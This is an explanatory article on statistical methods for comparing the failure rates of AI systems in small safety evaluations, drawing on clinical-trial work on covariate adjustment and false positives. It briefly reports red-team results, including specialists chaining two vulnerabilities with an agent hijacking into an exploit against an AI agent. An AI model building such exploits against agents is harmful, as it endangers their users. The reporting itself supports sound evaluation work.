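# Statistical error control when comparing AI systems with covariate adjustment in small evaluation samples

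## Comparing two AI systems on a small evaluation

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something it should not, such as helping with an attack or running a destructive command during a task. Evaluators often want to compare two systems, such as a new model and its predecessor, or one model with and without a safeguard. They run each system repeatedly, score every attempt, and ask whether the difference in results is larger than chance would produce. An attempt here means one prompt, conversation or agent episode, run on one system and scored once. A failure is an attempt with the unsafe outcome.

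Attempts differ in difficulty. A blunt request for malware is easier to refuse than a ten-turn manipulation, so if one system happens to face more of the manipulations, its failure rate will look worse than it should. Covariate adjustment methods correct for this using covariates, which are features of an attempt fixed before the system responds, such as prompt category or attack type. Most reasonable methods give nearly the same answer with thousands of attempts, but with a few dozen they can disagree, and some produce false positives (differences between two equally safe systems) more often than the 5 per cent their users expect. Much of what statisticians know about this problem comes from clinical trials, where a study of 60 patients raises the same difficulties as an evaluation of 60 attempts.

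### Yes/no outcomes, counts and rates

Most safety evaluations record only whether each attack succeeded. The results are summarized as the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

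A long agent episode can contain several unsafe actions, so some evaluators count them. A yes-or-no score would treat one forbidden command the same as nine. The usual starting model for counts is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, but real counts often vary more than that (overdispersion).

Failure rates give a better comparison than raw counts when the systems ran for different lengths of time. Suppose one system produces 6 failures in 400 hours of monitored use and another produces 9 in 250 hours. The rates are 0.015 and 0.036 failures per hour, and the rate ratio, the second divided by the first, is 2.4. The ratio of the raw counts is only 1.5, which understates the gap. The exposure, which is the denominator of the rate, can be measured in hours, requests or episodes.

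### What a significance test does

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones that takes 32 steps to break into. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the intrusion in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. An evaluator would want to know whether this difference means the newer version is more dangerous.

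A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, here that both versions have the same probability θ of completing the intrusion. Under that assumption the chance of any pair of results follows from the binomial distribution. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, write it out for the two arms of a trial, and the same formula serves for two AI systems with k_A failures in n_A attempts and k_B failures in n_B attempts:

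P(k_A, k_B) = C(n_A, k_A) · C(n_B, k_B) · θ^(k_A + k_B) · (1 − θ)^(n_A + n_B − k_A − k_B)

C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k attempts out of n. Next the analyst picks a test statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the systems are, such as the gap between their success rates. For each possible gap, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the result pairs that produce it. These totals form the null distribution, which describes how the gap would vary if the systems did not differ. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a gap at least as extreme as the one observed. With θ set to 0.45, the pooled rate of 9 in 20, two identical versions would end up three or more completions apart about 26 per cent of the time. A result of 6 against 3 is therefore weak evidence that the versions differ, but it is not evidence that they are equal.

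One step in that calculation is questionable because θ is unknown and the value used for it, 0.45, was estimated from the data. Tests differ considerably in how they handle such unknown quantities, and adjusting for covariates adds more of them.

By convention, an analyst declares a difference when the p-value falls below 0.05, the nominal level of the test. The type-I error rate, or false positive rate, is how often the test produces a p-value below that level when no difference exists. It matches the nominal level only if the null distribution is correct. A test with a type-I error rate of 9 per cent at a nominal 5 per cent produces nearly twice as many false positives as its users expect. A test can also reject too rarely, which reduces its power.

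Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that does exist, and it falls quickly as the difference shrinks. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed for the same power. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, for coding agents, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points requires about 9 runs per agent, where a run is one pass through a whole benchmark, and a gain of one point requires 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much the same agent's score varied from run to run on a single task. Telling apart the agents on one model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent.

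### Why the samples stay small

The obvious remedy is to collect more attempts, but this is often impractical because agent evaluations are slow and expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on AISI's hardest network simulation, Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. AISI completed 11 runs of the first and 12 of the second, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A hundred runs of GPT-6 Astra would take more than 4,000 hours and cost about $43,000. Both models succeeded every time and an older one never did, so that comparison hardly needs a statistical test. Intermediate results do need one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, according to Digital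 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Standard benchmarks cost less per task, but the total cost is still high. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of them at about $800, and the cost of 242 agent runs at about $46,000.

Human expertise is scarcer than money. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent. They found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless, then combined them with a hijacking of the agent to build an exploit that worked about half the time. Such work produces a handful of carefully built attacks rather than thousands of interchangeable ones.

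Rare failures also make a sample effectively small, even when the number of attempts is respectable. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 73 attempts per model to elicit harmful content. Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed none of them, but the 95 per cent interval for its failure rate still reached 5.0 per cent. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed six, or 8.2 per cent, with an interval from 3.8 to 16.8 per cent, and those six failures provide nearly all the information in the comparison.

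### Error bars below a few hundred attempts

The standard way to put error bars on a failure rate relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. With p̂ the observed rate in n attempts, the 95 per cent interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

and for the difference between two separately tested systems the two variances under the root simply add. A test follows at once: declare a difference if the interval for the difference excludes zero. All of this is sound when n is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out to see what happens when it is not.

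A simulation, repeated five times, drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the known true rate 92.5 per cent of the time, and at smaller sizes it did so less often. The formula also fails when a system succeeds or fails on every attempt. In that case p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies certainty about the true rate, even after only 30 attempts. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 100 per cent.

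For a single rate, there are simple replacement intervals. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate that is compatible with the data, with the standard error calculated at that rate instead of at the observed rate. For no failures in 30 attempts, it runs from 0 to about 11 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both kept close to their stated coverage even in tiny samples.

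In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found worse coverage for the normal-approximation interval than the earlier study did. The interval covered the true rate 69 per cent of the time at 15 items, 80 per cent at 30 and 91 per cent at 100, while the Wilson interval stayed near 95 per cent throughout. The two studies differ largely because they chose different true rates. Seven of Arawjo's twelve were at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent, where rates in safety evaluations tend to fall. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, fifteen attempts contain no failures about three times in four, and the normal-approximation interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the interval's coverage was better, at 85 per cent for 15 items and 91 per cent for 30.

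Comparisons based on the CLT do not necessarily produce many false positives, even when their error bars are too narrow. A type-I error happens only when the systems are equal, so the false-positive rate depends on how often the interval for the difference contains zero when the true difference is zero. In Bowyer and colleagues' supplementary simulations of two models answering the same questions, the CLT interval covered about as well as the Bayesian one when the models had equal true rates, but less well as the rates moved apart. Arawjo gives figures for the bootstrap, which builds intervals by resampling the data. On paired yes/no data, its basic version covered the true difference only 78 per cent of the time, yet the corresponding test falsely declared a difference in only 2.9 per cent of comparisons between equal systems, and 11 per cent in the worst scenario. When failures are rare,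 both systems often show none, so the estimated difference is zero with no error bar, which is correct if the systems are equal. Narrow error bars in an unadjusted comparison therefore distort the apparent size of a difference more reliably than they create a false one. The inflated false positives of adjusted tests need a separate explanation.

The two studies disagree about the best interval for paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. Arawjo found that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items and prefers an older adjusted formula by Bonett and Price. The formula's worst-case coverage was 91.7 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the Bayesian method, a small difference for samples of a few dozen. Neither study gives a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe. Bowyer and colleagues say they deliberately avoided giving one because it depends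 too much on context.

### Same prompts or separate attempts

In a paired design both systems receive the same prompts. Every prompt category and attack type then appears equally often on both sides, so no prompt covariate can bias the comparison. Pairing usually sharpens it as well. A prompt that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels when the analyst subtracts one outcome from the other. With c for the covariance between the two outcomes on the same prompt, the variance of the difference in failure rates is

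[ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2c ] / n

which shrinks as the systems' successes and failures line up.

Pairing seems worth using wherever it is possible, but often it isn't. A red-teamer who has just broken system A brings what they learned to system B. Attackers in a long conversation adapt to each reply, so two conversations with the same opening soon diverge. One system may have gone offline before the evaluators got access to the other. In these cases each system receives its own attempts (the separate-attempts design), and one system can get a harder set by chance.

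The comparison depends heavily on how attacks were allocated to the systems. If the evaluators allocated them at random, any imbalance is due to chance, which an ordinary test already allows for. If the best red-teamers chose to work on the newer model, the imbalance is systematic. This is confounding, and a p-value doesn't allow for it unless the analysis accounts for who attacked which system. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* (Morris, Walker and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction for medicine, where randomisation is standard, but evaluators of AI systems can't assume that attacks were randomised.

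### A running example

In a hypothetical evaluation, evaluators randomly split 60 attacks between two AI systems, A and B, so that each receives 30. The pool contains 20 attacks of each type: direct requests, role play (the attacker places the request in a fictional scenario) and multi-turn attacks.

| Attack type | A: failures / attempts | B: failures / attempts | Difference, B − A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
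| Direct request | 0/12 (0%) | 0/8 (0%) | 0 points |
| Role play | 2/10 (20%) | 4/10 (40%) | 20 points |
| Multi-turn | 4/8 (50%) | 9/12 (75%) | 25 points |
| All attempts | 6/30 (20%) | 13/30 (43%) | 23 points |

B looks much worse on the totals, but whether the gap counts as significant depends on how the standard error is calculated. The interval formula above, which adds the two variances, gives a standard error of 11.6 points and a p-value of about 0.045. An equally common textbook version uses the pooled failure rate of 19 in 60, because both systems have the same rate under the null hypothesis. It gives 12.0 points and a p-value of about 0.052. With thousands of attempts, the two versions would hardly differ. The example also has low power. If the true rates were 20 and 43 per cent, 30 attempts per system would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80 per cent chance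 of detecting it would require around 61 attempts each.

The totals also hide a difference in the types of attack each system received. Multi-turn attacks were by far the hardest to withstand. Of the 20, 13 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 20 role plays and none of the 20 direct requests. B received 12 of the multi-turn attacks and A received 8, while A received 12 of the direct requests. Even if B had failed at exactly A's rate on every type of attack, we would expect it to fail 8 times, compared with 6 for A, because of this difference. The allocation worked as intended, since random assignment gives one of the systems 12 or more of the 20 multi-turn attacks about 41 per cent of the time.

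### Why adjust

One reason to adjust for attack type is to make the comparison more precise. Some of the variation in outcomes comes from the type of attack rather than the system, about a third of the variance in the example. In a large sample, removing that part would improve precision about as much as running half as many attempts again. At 60 attempts the gain is smaller, because the analysis must also estimate how hard each type is. Adjusting for a covariate that does not predict failure brings no gain, and Morris and colleagues warn that it can reduce power in a small sample.

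The other reason to adjust is the chance imbalance itself. An unadjusted test keeps its error rate on average over all the random assignments that could have happened. But the evaluators can see that this assignment gave B more of the hard attacks, and an unadjusted test ignores that. Morris and colleagues would object to treating this as a separate reason, since in their view adjustment gains its power precisely by taking the actual balance into account. The distinction is still useful for planning an evaluation, because evaluators can estimate precision in advance but can see the imbalance only after the attempts are assigned.

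They add that the analysis should adjust for attack type even when the design forces balance, for instance by giving each system exactly ten attacks of each type. Otherwise the standard error is wrong, because it allows for imbalances that the design ruled out.

### Marginal and conditional differences

Covariate adjustment can estimate either of two quantities. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the probabilities that systems A and B fail on an attempt with covariate value x, and let w(x) be the share of attempts in the mix with that value.

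Conditional difference at x: p_B(x) − p_A(x)

Marginal difference: Σ w(x) · [ p_B(x) − p_A(x) ], summed over all values of x

In the example, the estimated conditional differences are 0, 20 and 25 points. Each attack type makes up a third of the pool, so the estimated marginal difference is their average, 15 points. The raw gap was 23 points, and the other 8 or so came from the uneven split of attack types between the systems. It is harder to tell whether the 15-point difference reflects more than chance, because the estimate rests on cells of 8 to 12 attempts.

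The marginal difference depends on the mix of attack types. If 90 per cent of attacks in deployment were direct requests and the rest were divided evenly between the other types, the same conditional differences would average little more than 2 points. Schnuerch and colleagues distinguish two versions of the average, one that takes the study's mix as given and one that treats it as a sample from a wider population of cases, so that the mix is also uncertain. The estimate can be the same in both versions, but its standard error differs, and in small samples a mismatch between the two versions can contribute to false positives.

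When two systems or treatments are balanced across subgroups, the overall difference in rates is an average of the subgroup differences, but the overall odds ratio may not be an average of the subgroup odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and logistic regression, the most common model for yes/no data, estimates effects as odds ratios. Morris and colleagues construct a trial with two equal groups of patients. In one group, 9 of 10 treated patients and 5 of 10 untreated patients die. In the other, 5 of 10 treated and 1 of 10 untreated die. The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 when the groups are pooled, although the treatment is perfectly balanced and has the same effect in both. The difference in death rates is 40 points in each group and overall. An evaluator who reports an adjusted odds ratio beside an unadjusted one may therefore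 see a difference that imbalance did not cause.

Statisticians have developed four main ways to adjust a comparison while controlling its false positive rate. Exact and stratified tests compare the systems within each attack type, or calculate the null distribution by enumerating the possible results. Regression methods model the probability of failure from the system and the covariates, then correct the standard errors for the small sample, but they can fail when a covariate predicts the outcome perfectly (separation). Resampling methods generate the null distribution from the evaluation's own data, for example by shuffling the system labels many times and recomputing the statistic. Hierarchical models treat prompts or groups of related attempts as draws from a common population, so the estimate for each one also uses data from the others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) advocate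 hierarchical models for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

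## How adjusting for covariates changes the false positive rate

Most adjusted tests work in the same way. They estimate the difference between the systems, divide it by its standard error, and declare a difference if the ratio lies beyond ±1.96, which a normal curve exceeds 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this a Wald test. The standard error is the square root of an estimated variance, and most of the trouble in small samples comes from that estimate. If it averages a fraction v of the true variance, two equally safe systems produce a false positive with a probability of about

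2 · [1 − Φ(1.96 · √v)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve lying below z. With v = 1 this gives 5 per cent. An estimate a fifth too small (v = 0.8) gives 8 per cent, and one that is half the true variance gives 17 per cent. An estimate twice the true variance gives 0.6 per cent.

*The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) points out that every method of estimating the variance relies on large-sample approximations, so adjusting can inflate the false positive rate when there are many covariates relative to the sample size. Several mechanisms can cause this inflation.

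### Fitted coefficients shrink the residuals

A linear regression predicts each outcome from the system and the covariates, using a coefficient for each predictor. Fitting the regression sets these coefficients so that the predictions are as close as possible to the observed outcomes. The remaining differences, called residuals, are used to estimate the noise in the outcomes, but they understate it because the coefficients were fitted to those same outcomes. If the noise has variance σ², then with n attempts and p coefficients the squared residuals sum to (n − p)σ² on average, rather than nσ².

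With 30 attempts and 6 coefficients (an intercept, one for the system, and four for a prompt category with five levels), the squared residuals sum to 24σ² on average. Dividing by 30 gives 0.8σ², which by the formula above raises the false positive rate to 8 per cent. The variance estimate is also noisy, which the normal table does not account for. If the noise is normally distributed, the correct table is the t distribution with 24 degrees of freedom (n − p), which has fatter tails. The false positive rate is then about 9 per cent, the chance that a value from this distribution exceeds 1.96 × √0.8, or 1.75, in either direction. Without the prompt category, dividing by 30 and using the normal table would give a rate of 7 per cent. With the category included, dividing by 24 and using the t table gives exactly 5 per cent.

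Standard software makes this correction for linear regression, but many formulas for other adjusted estimates omit it. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Variance Estimation for Saturated Fixed-Effect Specifications*, studied regressions with a separate coefficient for each of many groups. The uncorrected test's false positive rate depends on the ratio of coefficients to observations, and reaches 17 per cent when there is one coefficient for every two observations. A larger sample doesn't help if the number of coefficients grows in proportion.

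Standardisation, which averages a regression's predictions under each system, has the same weakness. In *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*, Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026) simulated trials with one covariate for every five patients. With a continuous outcome and a linear model, nominal 95 per cent intervals missed the true effect 14 per cent of the time with 50 patients, 13 per cent with 100 and 12 per cent with 200. In that model the miss rate is also the false positive rate. The estimates were close to unbiased. *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* also attributes the inflated false positive rate in trials of 30 patients to underestimated variance rather than to standardisation itself.

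Results were similar for yes/no outcomes. With 50 patients and 5 covariates, the standardised difference had a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points across trials, while the average reported standard error was 11.0. With 20 covariates, the average reported standard error fell to 7.5 points although the actual standard deviation was 13.0, and the intervals missed the true difference 28 per cent of the time.

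The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations with independent attempts. Adjusting for a prompt category with ten levels takes nine coefficients, so it is easy to use too many without noticing.

### Chance imbalance adds variance

An adjusted comparison compares attempts of the same type across systems, so a type that is unevenly split between them contributes less information. If noise is equal across types, a type with *a* attempts on system A and *b* on system B contributes *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b*) units of information. In the running example of 60 attacks, the role plays split 10–10 and contribute 5 units. The direct requests split 12–8 and the multi-turn attacks 8–12, so each contributes 4.8. The total is 14.6 units, compared with 15 under perfect balance, so the variance of the adjusted difference is 2.7 per cent higher.

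Siegfried, Senn and Hothorn (2021), in *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials*, give the average cost when the groups are equal in size and the covariates normally distributed. Fitting k covariate coefficients multiplies the variance by

(n − 3) / (n − 3 − k)

The multiplier is 1.04 for 60 attempts and two coefficients, but 1.17 for 30 attempts and four coefficients. In the second case, adjusting improves precision only if the covariates explain more than about 15 per cent of the variance in outcomes.

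Ordinary linear regression already includes the actual imbalance in its standard error, so imbalance does not create false positives there. Large-sample variance formulas omit it because the multiplier approaches 1 as n grows. With 30 attempts and four covariate coefficients, a formula that ignores both the imbalance and the lost degrees of freedom has a false positive rate of roughly 12 per cent. Ignoring both also accounts for what Alene and colleagues found. With 50 patients and 10 covariates, the reported standard error would be 77 per cent of the true one, and the simulation with continuous outcomes gave 76 per cent.

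### Repairing the adjusted log-rank test

A recent correction to a test from cancer research deals with both effects. The log-rank test compares the time until an event, which in an AI evaluation could be an agent's first unsafe action. Whenever an event occurs, the test takes the number of events on one system and subtracts the number expected if both systems were equally safe, given how many attempts on each are still running. The test statistic is the sum of these differences. In 2024 Ye, Shao and Yi published a version that adjusts for covariates, and later work found that it produced too many false positives in small trials.

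Krotka and Magirr (2026), in *Finite-sample correction for the covariate-adjusted log-rank test*, traced the problem to the variance estimate and derived a factor Γ by which to multiply it. With n₁ and n₀ patients in the two groups, n in total and k covariates,

Γ = n / [ n − (r − 1)k − r ] × { 1 + k · [ (n₀/n)² / (n₁ − k − 2) + (n₁/n)² / (n₀ − k − 2) ] }, where r = n₀/n₁ + n₁/n₀

The first factor restores the lost degrees of freedom. The test fits a separate regression in each group, which uses k + 1 coefficients, so the residual variance in a group of size n₁ averages only (n₁ − k − 1)/n₁ of its true value. Another term in the variance formula, for the difference between the two sets of fitted slopes, happens to add some of this back. The second factor is the average cost of imbalance. For groups of equal size Γ simplifies to

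n / (n − k − 2) × [ 1 + k / (n − 2k − 4) ]

With 200 patients, 10 covariates and equal groups, Γ is 1.06 × 1.06, or 1.12. Leaving Γ out of the variance estimate would raise the false positive rate of a one-sided test from 2.5 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. If one group were three times the size of the other, Γ would be 1.33 and the rate without it would be about 4.5 per cent. For 60 attempts split equally, with four covariate coefficients, Γ is 1.20, and leaving it out would raise the false positive rate of a two-sided test from 5 per cent to about 7.4 per cent.

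In simulations with 100,000 trials per scenario, the correction removed most of the inflation. Some remained when the groups were very unequal, but the unadjusted log-rank test also rejected too often in those scenarios. With 4,000 patients, the correction hardly mattered. The derivation assumes normally distributed covariates, and the smallest simulated trial had 200 patients, so applying the formula to 60 attempts and a few attack types is an extrapolation. The formula also corrects the variance estimate only on average and, unlike a t table, doesn't allow for the noise in that estimate.

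Other adjusted tests show the same pattern. *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* (Scheidegger, Wandel and Mütze, 2026) examined the win odds, a statistic that compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other and counts ties as half a win. Adjusting for covariates increased power but slightly inflated the false positive rate in small samples.

### Separation and sparse strata

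Logistic regression can fail outright when a covariate, the system label or some combination of them predicts the outcome perfectly, a problem called separation. In the running example, none of the 20 direct requests succeeded, so the model needs a coefficient of minus infinity to predict a failure probability of zero for them. Separation is complete if the prediction is perfect for every attempt and quasi-complete if it is perfect only for some, as in this example. The main causes are strong effects and too little data, according to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*. Too little data often means too few failures.

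*Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* notes that the simplest case of separation is a two-by-two table with a zero in it. The red-teaming study described earlier produced one, with no failures in 73 attempts for one Llama model and six in 73 for the other, so the estimated odds ratio is infinite. Software usually still returns a finite number. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* explains that this estimate is extreme and rather arbitrary, with a large standard error, and that checking whether the software converged often fails to reveal the problem. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a ratio near zero and a p-value near 1. Yet if the models were equally safe, all six failures would fall on one of them only 2.8 per cent of the time, so separation can hide a difference as well as distort its size.

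Separation also makes it harder to tell which method works best. Researchers who simulate logistic regression often discard the datasets with separation, and the same paper found that discarding even about 5 per cent of them substantially changes the apparent bias. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (2026) reports that existing variance estimators for standardisation can inflate false positives or fail entirely when events are rare.

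Sparse strata inflate the false positive rate even when the system's coefficient is finite. Suppose two systems each receive the same prompts once, and the analyst gives every prompt its own coefficient in a logistic regression. Prompts on which the systems agree do not affect the estimated difference between them. If B alone fails on 20 prompts and A alone on 10, the regression estimates a log odds ratio of 2 × ln(20/10), or 1.39, with a standard error of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.01. But if the systems are equally safe, each of the 30 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven happens about 10 per cent of the time. The regression doubles the log odds ratio and estimates only half of its true variance, so its false positive rate approaches 17 per cent. Adding prompts does not fix this because each one adds another coefficient.

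Less extreme versions inflate the false positive rate less. In *Adjusting for multiple prognostic factors in the analysis of randomised trials*, Kahan and Morris (2013) gave a separate coefficient to each of the up to 16 strata formed by four yes/no covariates. For time-to-event outcomes, the false positive rate was 7.4 to 8.5 per cent with 100 patients and still 5.5 to 5.8 per cent with 500. In simulations with yes/no outcomes, this approach performed much like simpler adjustment, although 3 to 4 per cent of the analyses with 100 patients failed to converge.

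### Robust standard errors are too small

The usual standard error formula for linear regression assumes that every outcome has the same variance. Yes/no outcomes violate this, since an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of failure has a variance of 0.25 and one with a 5 per cent chance has a variance of 0.0475. Robust (or sandwich) standard errors drop the assumption by using each attempt's own squared residual in place of a common variance.

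Those residuals are still too small. An attempt's residual shrinks according to its leverage h, the weight of its outcome in its own prediction. If all outcomes are equally noisy, with variance σ², the squared residual averages (1 − h)σ². Leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so 30 attempts and 6 coefficients give an average leverage of 0.2, the same shrinkage as before. But leverage can be very uneven. If A has 27 attempts and B only 3, each of B's attempts has a leverage of one third, and the robust formula underestimates B's variance by a third. B accounts for nine tenths of the uncertainty in the comparison, so the false positive rate is at least 10 per cent, even ignoring the noise from estimating a variance from three outcomes.

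*Robust Inference in Panel Data Models* (2023) describes the bias as severe when a few observations have extreme covariate values and the sample has fewer than about 250 units. Most of the evaluations considered here have far fewer. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) lists several modified versions that enlarge the residuals to compensate, but these can overcorrect. Halkiewicz found that, with one coefficient for every two observations, a widely recommended version pushed the false positive rate of a 5 per cent test below 1 per cent.

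### Overdispersed counts

Overdispersed counts have a variance larger than their mean, but a Poisson test sets the variance equal to the mean instead of estimating it from the data. If the true variance is twice the mean, v is 0.5 and the false positive rate is 17 per cent.

Mixing easy and hard episodes is enough to raise the false positive rate of a Poisson test. If half of an agent's episodes average 1 forbidden action and the other half average 5, the overall mean is 3. The variance is 7, with 3 from Poisson variation and 4 from the difference between the two kinds of episode. A Poisson test that ignores this difference has a false positive rate of about 20 per cent. Adjusting for a covariate lowers that rate if the covariate identifies the hard episodes. Adjustment won't help when an agent gets stuck in a loop and repeats one forbidden command nine times.

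Simulated false positive rates are close to the calculated ones. In *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, a Poisson test comparing two identical groups found a significant difference more than 22 per cent of the time when the variance exceeded twice the mean. The rate was 47 per cent when the variance was 8 times the mean and 58 per cent when it was 14 times the mean, compared with 49 and 60 per cent from the formula.

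A more flexible count model can still produce too many false positives. *Evaluating statistical models for overdispersed multiomics data* tested models on real immune cell counts after shuffling the variable of interest to remove any association. Poisson regression produced too many low p-values, and so did the quadratic form of the negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter for the excess variation. Pigorsch, Hothorn and Konietschke (2025) note in *Multiple Contrast Tests for Count Data* that small samples make it nearly impossible to check which distribution the counts follow.

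Totals of yes/no attempts can be overdispersed, although a single attempt cannot. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* warns of this for counts of successes and failures. If evaluators run ten attempts from each of several attack templates, and some templates nearly always work while others never do, the number of successes per template varies much more than a binomial distribution allows.

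### Discrete and skewed statistics

Even with a correct variance, the test statistic may not follow a normal distribution, because failure counts are whole numbers and so the statistic can take only certain values. Suppose two equally safe systems run for the same time and produce a and b failures, both Poisson distributed. Given the total number of failures, each one is equally likely to come from either system. The usual statistic is (b − a)/√(a + b), and the table shows how often it lies beyond ±1.96.

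| Total failures | Least uneven split declared a difference | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | none | 0% |
| 4 | 4–0 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.1% |

When there are few failures in total, one more can raise the test's false positive rate from zero to one in eight. Stratifying by attack type often leaves totals this small in each stratum.

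Unequal exposure skews the test statistic. Suppose two equally safe systems produced four failures in all, and A ran three times as long as B. B should account for one of the failures on average. The test rejects if B accounts for three or four, which happens 5.1 per cent of the time. It can't reject in the other direction, because even zero failures on B gives a ratio of only −1.15. The overall false positive rate is close to the intended 5 per cent, but every false positive makes B look worse, so a one-sided 2.5 per cent test for that conclusion has about twice its stated error rate. Pigorsch and colleagues found that a normal approximation for counts rejected too often in small samples even when they estimated each group's variance directly from the data, and they used resampling instead.

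### When a test is too cautious

If evaluators used a covariate to balance the comparison, a test that ignores that covariate rejects too rarely because its standard error is too large.

In the running example, attack type explains about a third of the variance in outcomes. If the evaluators had given each system exactly ten attacks of each type, the true variance of the difference would be two thirds of what an unadjusted test assumes, so v would be 1.5 and the false positive rate about 1.6 per cent. Pairing has the same effect. If both systems receive the same prompts and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, a test that treats the two sets of attempts as independent assumes twice the true variance and rejects 0.6 per cent of the time. Pairing would inflate the false positive rate only if the correlation were negative, with prompts that are hard for one system tending to be easy for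 the other.

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Inference of Covariate-Adjusted Randomized Experiments*, worked out how adjustment changes the false positive rate for several methods that balance covariates during assignment. They simulated experiments with 500 units and six covariates that together explained 60 per cent of the variance. One method assigned units in pairs, favouring whichever assignment kept the groups more alike. With this method, an ordinary t-test declared a difference between identical treatments only 0.18 per cent of the time. Adjusting for two of the covariates raised the rate to 0.6 per cent, adjusting for four raised it to 1.8 per cent, and adjusting for all six raised it to 5.2 per cent. Because the unadjusted t-test was so conservative, it also missed more real differences, detecting them 9 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the fully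 adjusted test.

Evaluators who balance on two covariates, such as attack type and language, also have to decide whether to adjust for each separately or for every combination. Kahan and Morris found that separate adjustment was too cautious when the covariates interacted strongly and the combinations were about equally common. But in simulations modelled on three real medical datasets, the interactions had to be at least 2.5 to 7.5 times their observed size before this mattered. The problem may be more likely in AI evaluations, since an attack that works in only one language is a very strong interaction. Adjusting for every combination would account for such an interaction, but it would add coefficients and leave fewer observations in each stratum.

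## Exact, paired and stratified tests

Most of the excess false positives described so far come from estimating a variance with a fitted model. Evaluators can avoid that step by balancing the covariates when they assign the attacks, then using a test whose null distribution comes from counting the possible results. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends this approach, arguing that randomising within strata can often capture the gains of regression adjustment without its potential drawbacks.

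Such tests are useful because they assume little, and evaluators can arrange for most of what they do assume. If attempts are independent, or if attacks were randomly assigned to systems, the false positive rate has a proven upper limit at any sample size. The results are also easy to check, because a reader who has the table of failures can recompute the p-value in a spreadsheet. Checking a regression requires the individual records, the code and some knowledge of how the software handles separation.

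### Freedman's critique of logistic regression

The best-known argument against modelling the results of a randomised experiment is in Freedman's *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008). It starts from a framework that Jerzy Neyman devised in 1923 for agricultural trials. Each subject has two potential outcomes, one under treatment and one without it, and we see only one of them. In an AI evaluation, each attack has one outcome on system A and another on system B. The outcomes are fixed and only the assignment is random, with probabilities the experimenters know because they chose them.

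A logistic regression depends on much stronger assumptions, namely that the log odds of failure are a sum of one term for the system and one for each covariate, and that the remaining variation is independent noise with a particular distribution. Random assignment doesn't make these assumptions true or give any reason to prefer a logistic curve to another S-shaped one.

Freedman simulated experiments in which the logistic model was wrong. The treatment raised the success rate from about 50 to about 72 per cent, a difference in log odds of 0.94. With 5,000 subjects the regression coefficient averaged 1.13, so a large sample did not remove the error. With a covariate more closely tied to the outcome, the coefficient was around 3. Standardisation gave 0.94 even though the model was wrong.

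Part of that gap is the difference between marginal and conditional odds ratios, which would exist even if the model were correct. The critique also applies more to estimates than to false positives. If each attack would have the same outcome under either system, the assignment has no effect on the outcomes, so reshuffling it gives an exact p-value for any statistic, including one from a wrong regression. Freedman recommends this test and advises comparing simple rates before fitting any model.

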